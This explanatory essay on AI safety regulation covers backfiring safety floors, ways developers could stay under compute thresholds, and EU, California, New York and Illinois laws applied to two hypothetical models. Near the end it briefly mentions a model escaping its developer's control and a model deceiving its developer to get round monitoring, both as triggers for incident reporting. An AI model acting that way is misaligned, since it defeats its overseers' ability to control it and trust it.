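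A floor of 1 on the specialist alone would also double safety, but the base developer would do so little safety work that the specialist would only break even. At that level, the floor on the base developer changes who bears the cost but not how safe the product is.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the specialist backfires whenever both companies receive a share of the revenue. The range of floors that backfire is wider when the base developer's share is larger. With the costs used here, it runs from 0.45 to 0.5 if the base developer gets 20% of the revenue, and from roughly 0.3 to 0.5 if it gets 80%. A floor at or above the level the companies would reach without rules cannot backfire.

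These calculations hold the revenue split fixed, but in the paper's proof the companies can agree on a new split once they know the floor. Under the 0.49 floor, the base developer then takes about 88% of the revenue and invests 0.245, almost as much as before, while the specialist only breaks even. Safety is still 0.49, but a regulator that checked only whether base developers had cut their safety budgets would miss the problem.

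### What happens when the base developer is also liable

The model includes floors but not liability, so it does not directly cover using the two together. A rough extension suggests that the same problem can arise. Suppose the base developer's expected damages fall by 0.5 for each unit of safety in the finished product, and revenue is still split equally. The base developer then gains 1 from each unit instead of 0.5. With no floors, it invests 0.5 and the specialist adds 0.25, bringing the product's safety to 0.75.

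A floor of 0.6 on the specialist would raise safety from 0.5 to 0.6 if there were no liability. With liability, the same floor lowers safety from 0.75 to 0.6, because the base developer cuts its investment to about 0.05 and leaves the rest to the specialist. The base developer pays more in damages but saves more than that in safety costs. Any specialist floor between 0.5 and 0.75 would undo part of the gain from liability. Adding a floor of 0.5 on the base developer would restore safety to 0.75.

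With two companies, a standard for one can weaken the effect of liability on the other. This cannot happen in Shavell's model, where the standard and liability apply to the same firm.

### Why another model finds no backfiring

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) is more reassuring, because in its model a minimum safety level for firms that use a language model never lowers the provider's investment in safety. The provider sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use the language model for customer service. These firms lose money when it makes unsafe mistakes, so they pay for additional safety training. The minimum either changes nothing or raises total investment in safety.

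Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' use of simple costs and the fact that they don't model competition and bargaining directly. How downstream companies respond to the provider also seems important. Laufer and colleagues' specialist adds the same amount of safety however little the base developer has done, unless a floor forces it to do more, whereas Tsoy's firms aim for a certain total and make up any shortfall themselves. In Tsoy's model, a weak floor therefore gives the provider no new opportunity to cut back, because its customers would make up the shortfall even without the floor.

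Tsoy's assumption is plausible for a travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice, since the agency's reputation suffers. It is less plausible for an attack on strangers, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. In Tsoy's model, strict floors also reduce profits and could lead firms to stop using the AI or the provider to leave the market.

Laufer and colleagues' result is also limited when applied to catastrophes. In their model, companies invest in safety because customers pay for it. If customers would pay nothing extra to protect strangers, the base developer would do no safety work that a weak floor could displace, unless liability or something else had already led it to do some. Both models also assume that companies always obey the floor and that the regulator can measure safety on a single scale. Neither has been tested against the behaviour of real AI companies.

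Laufer and colleagues simulate nearly 50,000 cases of a version in which companies choose performance as well as safety. Weak floors on the specialist again backfire. In one set of simulations where only the specialist is regulated, the base developer consistently invests in performance alone and leaves safety to the specialist. An evaluation of the finished product would not show this division of labour, and that matters if some dangers can be removed only during the original training.

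### Staying below a threshold

A developer can also respond to a rule by keeping its model outside the rule's scope. Suppose, as an invented example, that the duties attached to a threshold of 10^26 operations cost $20 million, and that each additional 10^25 operations would earn the developer $8 million after training costs. A developer that planned to use 1.2 × 10^26 operations would stop at the threshold, because it would give up only $16 million and avoid the $20 million cost. If it had planned to use 1.3 × 10^26, stopping would mean giving up $24 million, so it would continue and comply.

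Avoiding the duties by using less training compute is a more serious problem if a developer can do it without giving up capability. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines several techniques that might make this possible. Without such techniques, only models near the threshold would escape the duties, and they would be slightly weaker as a result.

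| Technique | Possible effect on counted compute | Main obstacle for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an existing model | No saving, but some laws may not count the fine-tuning | Usually changes general capabilities little unless it is extensive |
| Reusing a model, for example by distillation | Up to about a tenfold saving | Needs a capable model to learn from |
| Expanding a smaller trained model | A saving of 20% to 76% | Needs a suitable smaller model |
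| Using more compute for each answer | About a hundredfold saving for 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute | Makes every answer more expensive |

Pistillo and Villalobos cite an experiment in which the best distilled models matched ordinary models with 60% less training compute. At that rate, a model that would have needed 2 × 10^26 operations could be trained with 8 × 10^25, below the American reporting threshold. They also describe a developer that trains a large teacher model, never sells it, and distils it into a smaller product. The product would stay below the threshold, and a regulator that looked only at models on the market might miss the teacher.

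The savings are uncertain because most of the experiments were not designed to measure them. A developer that relies on inference to avoid regulation also pays the higher inference cost every time someone uses the model, whereas it pays for training only once.

Exemptions can influence developers similarly. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, which gives a developer a reason to release just enough of its model to qualify. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) analyse this choice in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* and find that the effect of changing the penalty or the definition of openness depends on how well the developer's model performs before a specialist adapts it.

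### What developers have done so far

Most evidence on threshold avoidance consists of predictions. Pistillo and Villalobos show that developers could use these techniques to avoid duties, but they do not identify one that has. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues more broadly that companies respond to risk-based rules by moving functions to other organisations or countries and passing risk to downstream users. This is a reasonable expectation, but the argument for it is conceptual.

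A fall in training compute does not show that a developer was avoiding a rule. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but better post-training is enough to explain this. Developers also have an ordinary commercial reason to distill models, since smaller models cost less to run. To show avoidance, a researcher would need evidence such as internal documents or an unusual number of models just below a legal threshold.

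In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. The data-speed limit was 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with that speed reduced to 400 gigabytes per second and its computing performance largely unchanged. A year later the government dropped the data-speed condition, which brought the A800 under the restrictions.

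The chip case shows that a large AI company will redesign a product around a numerical limit when enough revenue depends on doing so. Nvidia had a stronger incentive than most model developers because the rule threatened to stop sales, whereas reporting duties only add costs. Nvidia could also meet the limit easily by slowing one feature while keeping most of the chip's value.

Companies have also treated jurisdictions differently. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold its forthcoming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. The dispute was mainly about data protection, so it does not show how developers respond to compute thresholds. Withholding a product also differs from moving its development abroad. Withholding a dangerous model gives European users some protection, but criminals elsewhere could still use it to attack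 a European water supply.

### Counting all the compute

Legislators can make avoidance harder by counting all the compute that contributes to a model. SB 1047 left a gap by counting fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above the threshold. A developer could apparently have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, fine-tuned it with another 9 × 10^25, and stayed outside the bill.

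The EU's AI Act applies its threshold of 10^25 operations to cumulative compute, including fine-tuning before release. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines give two ways to estimate the total, from the hardware used or from the model's architecture. This partly answers Hooker's complaint that governments had not explained how to count. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines are not legally binding, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

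Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that any further development of a model by its original provider, or by others on the provider's behalf, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer therefore cannot restart the compute count by renaming an updated model or paying a contractor to fine-tune it.

The guidelines treat independent companies differently. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot determine or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other models, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The company's duties as provider cover only the modification.

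This rule exempts companies that make small changes, but it could miss the combined effect of several such changes. If three independent companies each added 30% of the original compute to the same model, they would nearly double the total without any of them crossing the one-third threshold. The Commission could still intervene, because it judges case by case whether a change is significant. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach one third, so for now the rule does not affect most downstream companies.

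Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a lower threshold, counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because they estimate that about this much reliably improves general performance. They would add up separate rounds of fine-tuning so that a developer could not stay under 15% by dividing the work. But developers could exploit any such threshold. A developer that trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned it with another 14% would use slightly more than 10^26 in total, but none of the fine-tuning would count.

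For distillation, the paper proposes either covering every student model whose teacher exceeds the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for reused models. The first option closes the loophole for developers who distill from a large teacher they never sell, but it could cover many small, harmless students. The second depends on reuse cutting compute by close to tenfold, which is the top of the paper's estimated range.

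Increased use of inference is harder to address by counting compute. Ansari finds that the EU, American and British compute regimes do not cover it. Regulators could instead monitor how people use a model once it is running. Ansari examines twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference and finds that fifteen rely on technology that major providers already use commercially. However, that finding assumes that the provider cooperates, and none of the twenty would be adequate against a government determined to evade them.

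### Regulating the company

A threshold can also apply to a company instead of to each model. Suppose a developer trains five models a year with 6 × 10^25 operations each. No model reaches 10^26, but the company uses 3 × 10^26 in total. A company-based threshold could use that total, or the company's revenue or research spending. It would cover an unsold teacher model and the products distilled from it, and the company could not avoid the threshold by moving compute from one model to another.

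California combined the two approaches in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and other major modifications. It imposes heavier duties on those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Affiliates' revenue counts toward that total, so a developer cannot avoid these duties by putting its model in a subsidiary with little revenue.

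Splitting a project between unaffiliated companies is harder to prevent. The EU guidelines address one form of this, in which several organisations develop a model together. The coordinator is then typically the provider, although the consortium itself may be, and the provider is responsible for the whole model even if each member supplied only part of the compute.

Revenue is difficult to manipulate without giving up sales, but it is a poor measure of danger. A new company with rich investors and no customers could train a frontier model and avoid SB 53's heavier duties. A legislature could cover such companies by applying the duties to any company that exceeds either a revenue limit or a limit on total compute. This rule would also cover some large companies that do nothing dangerous, which is tolerable if the initial duty is only to report.

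### Why effort moves to what the law measures

Even a developer that accepts regulation may shift its effort between dangers. The standard analysis is Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), which studies workers with several tasks. If effort on one task makes effort on the others harder, and an employer rewards the task that is easiest to measure, workers neglect the rest. Holmström and Milgrom gave the example of teachers paid according to test scores, who may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking. Sometimes an employer does better to pay a fixed wage than to reward only part of the job.

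Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer's safety team has 100 weeks of work to divide between biological and cyber dangers. Each danger could cause $10 billion of harm, and the chance of harm from each is

2% × e^(−weeks/25)

When no test is required, the team divides its time equally. The legislature then requires a biological test that takes 80 weeks to prepare for and pass.

| | Weeks on biological danger | Weeks on cyber danger | Total expected harm |
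|---|---|---|---|
| No required test | 50 | 50 | $54 million |
| Required biological test, same team | 80 | 20 | $98 million |
| Required biological test, 30 more weeks of staff time | 80 | 50 | $35 million |

The biological danger shrinks, but total expected harm rises by more than 80% because the team neglects the cyber danger. A regulator that looked only at the test results would think the rule had worked. If the developer can hire more staff, the same test reduces total harm by about a third.

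Liability for untested harms gives the developer a reason to hire staff to restore the 30 weeks of cyber work. If the developer has $4 billion in assets and victims would win half the time, restoring that work lowers its expected damages by about $12.6 million, so it would hire the staff if they cost less than that. It would lose this reason if passing the biological test also protected it from suits over cyberattacks. A compliance defence should therefore cover, at most, the dangers that the standard addresses.

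Liability is only a partial remedy, because victims of some cyberattacks could never trace the harm to the model, and a developer cannot quickly hire more experts if none are available. Holmström and Milgrom's analysis suggests another remedy, which is to assign easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. If outside evaluators ran the biological test, the developer's own team would have more time to look for dangers that nobody had listed.

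Work done to pass a test for one danger can also reduce untested dangers. Better monitoring of users, for instance, might reduce both biological and cyber misuse, so a test for either one could help with both if it encouraged such monitoring. Developers are most likely to neglect untested dangers when the required work is useful only for passing the test.

### When a cap cancels an added policy

Climate policy has a clear example of one instrument cancelling another's effect. In the EU's Emissions Trading System, power stations and factories must hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and they can trade these allowances. Suppose the government fixes the supply at 100 million allowances and then subsidises wind farms that replace 5 million tonnes of emissions from coal. The coal plants now need 5 million fewer allowances, so the price falls, other companies buy the spare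 allowances, and total emissions stay at 100 million tonnes.

Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pressing a waterbed down in one place raises it elsewhere. The subsidy does not reduce emissions while the cap is fixed and companies use every allowance, though it may have other benefits, such as making wind power cheaper. Christoph Böhringer and Knut Einar Rosendahl showed in *Green Promotes the Dirtiest* (2010) that adding a renewable energy quota to a cap can even increase output from the dirtiest power plants, because they gain most from cheaper allowances.

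The EU later weakened the waterbed effect. Its Market Stability Reserve began operating in 2019. In years when the surplus exceeded 833 million allowances, the reserve initially withheld from auction a number equal to 24% of the surplus. Since 2023, the EU has cancelled allowances in the reserve above a certain limit. A subsidy that adds to the surplus can therefore reduce the number of allowances in the long run.

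If a wind farm frees 1 million allowances and nobody uses them, the 24% rule withholds 240,000 in the first year and about 560,000 over three years, assuming the surplus stays above 833 million throughout. If the EU eventually cancels those 560,000, the wind farm reduces total emissions by 560,000 tonnes instead of none. Grischa Perino's 2018 analysis, *New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed*, calls the effect temporary, since it lasts only while the surplus is large enough to trigger the reserve.

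AI differs from capped carbon emissions in an important respect, because no law fixes the total harm that AI may cause. When one developer makes its model safer, that does not free an allowance for another to make its model more dangerous. AI harms also aren't interchangeable the way tonnes of carbon dioxide are, so preventing a fraud does not offset an attack on a water supply. An added AI safety rule may be redundant or backfire, but nothing guarantees that other developers will cancel its effect exactly.

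A fixed resource acts somewhat like a cap. If the number of expert testers cannot grow, requiring more tests of one model means fewer tests of others. Hooker's proposal to set the compute threshold at a percentile of each year's models would similarly fix the share of models under scrutiny. If a developer used distillation to move a capable model below the threshold, another model would take its place above it. The regulator would examine as many models as before, but the newly included model might be less dangerous than the one it replaced.

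## Four legal packages applied to the same two models

Two hypothetical companies each release a general-purpose model in early 2028, when the main duties in the AI laws of the EU, California, New York and Illinois are all due to be in force. The first company trained its model with 2 × 10^26 operations and had $2 billion in revenue the year before. The second used 8 × 10^24 operations, a twenty-fifth as many, and had $50 million in revenue. It makes up for the smaller training run with heavy inference.

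The small model could be just as dangerous as the large one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that extra inference can replace about 99% of training compute, and the small model would need it to replace only 96% to match the large one. The comparison below assumes that both models are equally useful to criminals trying to shut down a water supply.

### Thresholds, dates and penalties

| Law | Training compute that triggers the main duties | Revenue condition | Start date | Maximum penalty |
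|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | None | August 2, 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2, 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
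| Illinois, SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million | January 1, 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, its term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users.

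The state thresholds are fixed. The California law, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, counts post-training but not inference towards the total. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use almost identical definitions.

New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois enacted its own law in July. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three state laws "substantially harmonized" and expects them to work as a national standard, because leading developers will operate in all three states. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues instead see an "emerging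 patchwork" in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The three laws cover nearly the same companies, but their requirements differ more.

### The large model

The large model is above every threshold, and its developer's revenue is high enough for the heavier state duties.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | Notice to the Commission, technical documents, serious incidents | Safety framework, transparency report, incidents within 15 days | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours, plus a disclosure statement | As in New York |
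| Testing | By the company, and by the Commission if it chooses | By the company, as its framework provides | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit of compliance |
| After a bad result | The company must reduce the risk | The company must follow its framework | As in California | As in California |
| Power to stop release | The Commission | None in the statute | None in the statute | None in the statute |
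| Payment for harm | Product liability and national law | Ordinary tort law | Ordinary tort law | Ordinary tort law |

In the EU, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model will pass 10^25 operations. It will usually know this before training starts. None of the three states requires the company to report training compute, although all three use compute as their trigger. The company works out for itself whether it has passed 10^26. The transparency report it publishes on release gives the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions, but need not mention compute.

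New York and Illinois also require a disclosure statement from any large developer that develops or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement must identify the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts for officials. It must also include anything else the state agency asks for, so either agency could probably demand compute figures without new legislation.

The AI Act requires the company to evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a criminal might, and to reduce the systemic risks it finds. The state laws instead require the company to write a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it decides whether to release a model. A California State Assembly committee noted that SB 53 does not prescribe particular standards for these disclosures. New York's law is slightly stricter because the company must describe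 "in detail" how it handles each subject.

With each release, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It must also comply with its own framework, so a bad result in these states obliges the company to do whatever the framework promised. A cautious lawyer has a reason to keep the framework vague, because a precise promise, such as withholding any model that helps a novice build a biological weapon, is much easier to enforce than a promise to take appropriate measures.

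No government has to approve the release. The Commission can restrict or withdraw the model if it finds a serious systemic risk, but the state laws give officials no such power. New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to operate without a disclosure statement. This differs from licensing because the company can file the statement whatever its tests found. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) gives New York's penalty for failing to file as $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, and the penalty in Illinois is the same.

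### Whether the penalties are large enough

In the earlier testing example, a test cost $5 million. Suppose the large model's developer promised this test in its framework and then skipped it, and each state counts this as one violation. California could fine the company $1 million. All three states together could fine it $3 million for a first violation and $7 million for a later one. The company would expect to lose more than it saved only for a later violation, and only if it expected at least a 71% chance of paying all three fines in full.

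The EU's maximum fine for a company with $2 billion in revenue is $60 million. If skipping the test broke the AI Act, a chance of just over 8% of receiving that fine would be enough to make the company run the test. The chance would have to be 67% to make the company pay for the $40 million fix in the same example.

For this company, lawsuits are probably a stronger threat than fines. If it released a dangerous model that would cause $2 billion of harm, it would expect to pay $1 billion, assuming that victims would win half the time and that it could pay for all the harm. That is far more than the $90 million at which it would test voluntarily. The state penalties matter more for harms that victims could rarely trace to the model.

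### What victims could claim

In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, so it would cover both models. It counts software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Member states must write it into national law, and national courts will apply it.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, mainly for death, injury and damage to private property. A family that fell ill from untreated water could claim, but the water company would have to use other national law to recover its own losses. The family would have to show that a model is defective if criminals can use it to attack a water supply, and courts have not yet decided whether it is. Breach of a mandatory safety rule can create a presumption of defect, so a violation of the AI Act might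 help the family.

In the three states, victims would rely mainly on negligence and product liability law. All three statutes leave existing remedies in place. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) shows that New York's clause preserving those remedies had not changed since April when the site checked it on November 10, 2026. The New York and Illinois laws also state that they create no private right to sue over violations, and in California only the Attorney General can seek the penalties. New York's law expressly allows a large developer to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, which would include the attackers.

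The statutes still help victims indirectly. A published framework is evidence of the precautions the company thought necessary, and a transparency report is evidence of what it knew before release. If the company promised a test and did not run it, victims could point to that specific omission.

### The small model

The small model falls below every threshold.

| | EU | California, New York and Illinois |
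|---|---|---|
| Reports | Technical documents and a public summary of training data | None |
| Testing for catastrophic risk | None, unless the Commission designates the model | None |
| After a bad result | No automatic duty, but the Commission could designate the model | No duty under these laws |
| Power to stop release | The Commission, if it finds a serious systemic risk | None in these statutes |
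| Payment for harm | Product liability and national law, up to what the company can pay | Ordinary tort law, up to what the company can pay |

EU law comes closest to covering this model. Another 2 × 10^24 operations of fine-tuning, a quarter of the original training run, would bring the total to the EU threshold of 10^25. If the company had used 3 × 10^24 operations to generate synthetic training data, the EU total would be 1.1 × 10^25, because an explanatory passage in the AI Act includes such compute. The state definitions mention only training and later modifications, and the model would be far below their threshold even if they included the compute used for synthetic data.

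The Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold is the only part of the four packages that could bring heavy inference under the rules for catastrophic risk. But the company doesn't have to notify the Commission or send it evaluation results, so officials would need to learn of the danger from someone else. The independent experts who advise the Commission can alert it if they have tested the model themselves or seen someone else's results.

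California's legislators foresaw this gap. They wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that new legislation may then be needed. From January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law covers it, and whether outsiders can check. Those criteria favour training compute over inference compute. The Legislature would have to approve any change.

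Liability gives the small company little reason to test its model or fix a known danger. If it has $50 million in assets and victims win half the time, it expects to pay $25 million for releasing a dangerous model. In the testing example, a developer fixes a known danger when it expects to pay at least $40 million, and tests voluntarily at $90 million. If victims always won, the small company would expect to pay $50 million, which is enough to make it fix a known danger but not to make it look for one. Cheaper tests and fixes would narrow the difference between the two companies, but for now the state laws place duties only on the other developer, which has more to lose and already has good reason to fear lawsuits.

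None of the laws in the comparison requires either company to insure against catastrophic harm, so victims of the small model could win in court and still collect very little.

### Exchanging the revenues

The compute and revenue conditions have separate effects. If the companies exchanged revenues, the developer of the large model would have only $50 million in revenue and would be an ordinary frontier developer in all three states. It would have to publish a basic transparency report and report serious incidents, but it would not need a framework, risk summaries or an auditor. The main civil penalties would not apply to it, because all three penalty clauses cover only large frontier developers. A well-funded start-up could therefore ignore the reporting deadline without risking the $1 million fine.

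The developer of the small model would have no duties under the three laws even if it had $2 billion in revenue. If the same company also owned the large model, the small one would still not be covered, because the required framework applies only to a company's frontier models. The company could publish an elaborate risk assessment for the large model and nothing for the small one.

A company that only builds on someone else's model is also outside New York's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Placing the duties on the original developer avoids a danger identified in Laufer and colleagues' model, where safety falls when a weak minimum applies only to the company that adapts the AI model. But the state duties mainly concern disclosure, so they do not set a safety minimum for the original developer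 either.

### An attack that the state laws might not cover

All three states define catastrophic risk in the same way. The model must contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
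- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

If criminals used the large model to plan a cyberattack on a water supply but directed each step themselves, the attack would not clearly meet any of these conditions, because humans would have supervised the model. The company's framework need not address this danger, and a successful attack would not necessarily be a reportable incident, even if it caused $5 billion in damage. The same damage would count if the model ran the attack alone. SB 1047 had a damage threshold half as high and would have covered both attacks, provided the model gave precise instructions for the one that humans directed.

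The distinction matters because the most likely attackers are people who want to keep control of the attack. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property, with no dollar threshold or condition about human oversight. The large model's developer would therefore be more likely to have to report the attack under EU law than under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

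In the three states, the theft of model weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A company that discovered a theft before anyone had used the weights might therefore not have to report it, although a warning would be most useful then. By contrast, a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring can trigger a report before anyone is hurt, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

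### What Illinois's auditor will check

The Illinois audit is the clearest case of one instrument using another's output. From 2028, the large model's developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the rules on frameworks, risk summaries and truthful statements. The auditor can see unredacted documents. The developer pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

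*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, presents this as a move from disclosure to verification. The auditor does verify the company's compliance, but does not have to test the model. If the framework calls for a weak biological test and the company runs that test properly, the auditor can report full compliance. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess risk, but the law does not set how much outside testing the company must pay for.

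The audit also does not have to cover incident reports, which are addressed in a different section of the statute. It happens only once a year, so an auditor who visited the company in February might not review a model released in March until the following year. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its software. They would combine periodic audits with automated monitoring and a new review after every major release.

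The enacted law gives the public more information than the California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill suggested. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. State officials can also ask for access, but the company can redact trade secrets and security details from their version. The report can help victims, and the Attorney General can use it to identify where to seek a penalty.

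California has taken the opposite approach by regulating auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, its author. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day as SB 813, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Either of the hypothetical companies could volunteer for an assessment, and the small one might do so to win cautious customers.

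The California and Illinois laws could support each other. Illinois asks auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but standards for frontier AI are still at an early stage. California is now supposed to identify such standards and check who is competent to apply them. If Illinois auditors adopted California's standards, their reports might also serve as evidence in a California court under SB 813. But Illinois does not require auditors to appear on California's registry, so this depends on auditors and officials choosing to cooperate.

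Bommasani and colleagues' report to California's governor proposed a "trust but verify" approach, with a single package of published safety information, whistleblower protection, incident reports and outside evaluation. California's SB 53 adopted the first three and left outside evaluation largely up to the company. Illinois then made part of the verification compulsory.

### Where information stops

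Incident reports are less public than frameworks. All three states exempt them from public-records laws and publish only anonymised totals. This protects security details, but it also prevents victims from getting a report by asking the state. The exemptions do not mention court proceedings, so victims who sue could presumably still demand the company's own copy. They would first need a reason to suspect that the model was involved.

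The different deadlines matter little to the large model's developer, because it must prepare a report for New York and Illinois within 72 hours, well before California's 15-day limit. It must still send California a report. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

A future federal rule could remove some of this duplication, because all three states can accept a suitable federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own. New York would still require a copy of each report, and Illinois would accept the federal rule only if it also required comparable independent audits. A company therefore could not use a weak federal reporting rule to avoid Illinois's audit unless Congress pre-empted the state law.

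Missing compute figures are harder to replace. If the large model's developer wrongly claimed to have used 9 × 10^25 operations, it would avoid the framework, audit and incident-reporting requirements in all three states, and so would have no auditor who might find the error. An employee might reveal it. New protections in California and Illinois cover employees who report violations or catastrophic dangers, but only if they are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Older whistleblower laws may protect an engineer elsewhere in the company. The amended RAISE Act contains no whistleblower section.

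The EU's notification rule would make the same false claim harder to sustain. The company would already have told the Commission about the model when it expected to pass 10^25 operations, and the claimed 9 × 10^25 is still well above that threshold. It would gain nothing in the EU unless it understated the figure by more than 95%.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for AI safety (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The agreement is not legally enforceable, so on its own it adds no penalty, no power to stop a release and no right to compensation.

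The accord could still have legal effects through the state laws. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, and New York and Illinois have the same rule. If the large model's developer signed the accord and later falsely claimed to have an independent auditor, all three states could fine it for the false claim, but not for breaking the accord. The small model's developer is not a frontier developer, so the same claim would not break these statutes, though general laws against deceptive advertising might apply.

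For the large developer, the accord's promise of an outside auditor partly overlaps with Illinois's requirement. The promise would add more if the auditor tested models as well as reviewing paperwork, or if the company began the audits before 2028.

### Enforcement so far

No fine under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models appears to have become public by early December 2026. SB 53 had been in force for eleven months and the Commission's enforcement powers for four. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. The absence of fines could mean that developers are complying, that officials are still hiring staff, or that nobody has detected violations.

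Starting January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report on critical safety incidents, and the state's Attorney General must report on whistleblower complaints. New York's incident reports begin in 2028, and Illinois's first is due by January 1, 2029. The Illinois audits will probably provide the most useful early evidence on compliance, because the published reports will name companies and describe how they departed from the law.

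Nobody has published a study that measures whether any of the four packages has reduced harm. Counting catastrophes will not show this soon. If a package halved the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the chance of ten years without one would rise only from 82% to 90%, so a quiet decade would be weak evidence that the package worked. A rise in reported incidents would be just as hard to interpret, because models could have become more dangerous or developers more honest.

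Researchers could learn more from what developers do before an accident. They could compare how many tests each company ran before and after its duties began, how often the results delayed a release, and whether models just below a threshold received less testing than those just above it. The state laws will provide part of this information for the large model, through its published risk summaries, but none for the small model.
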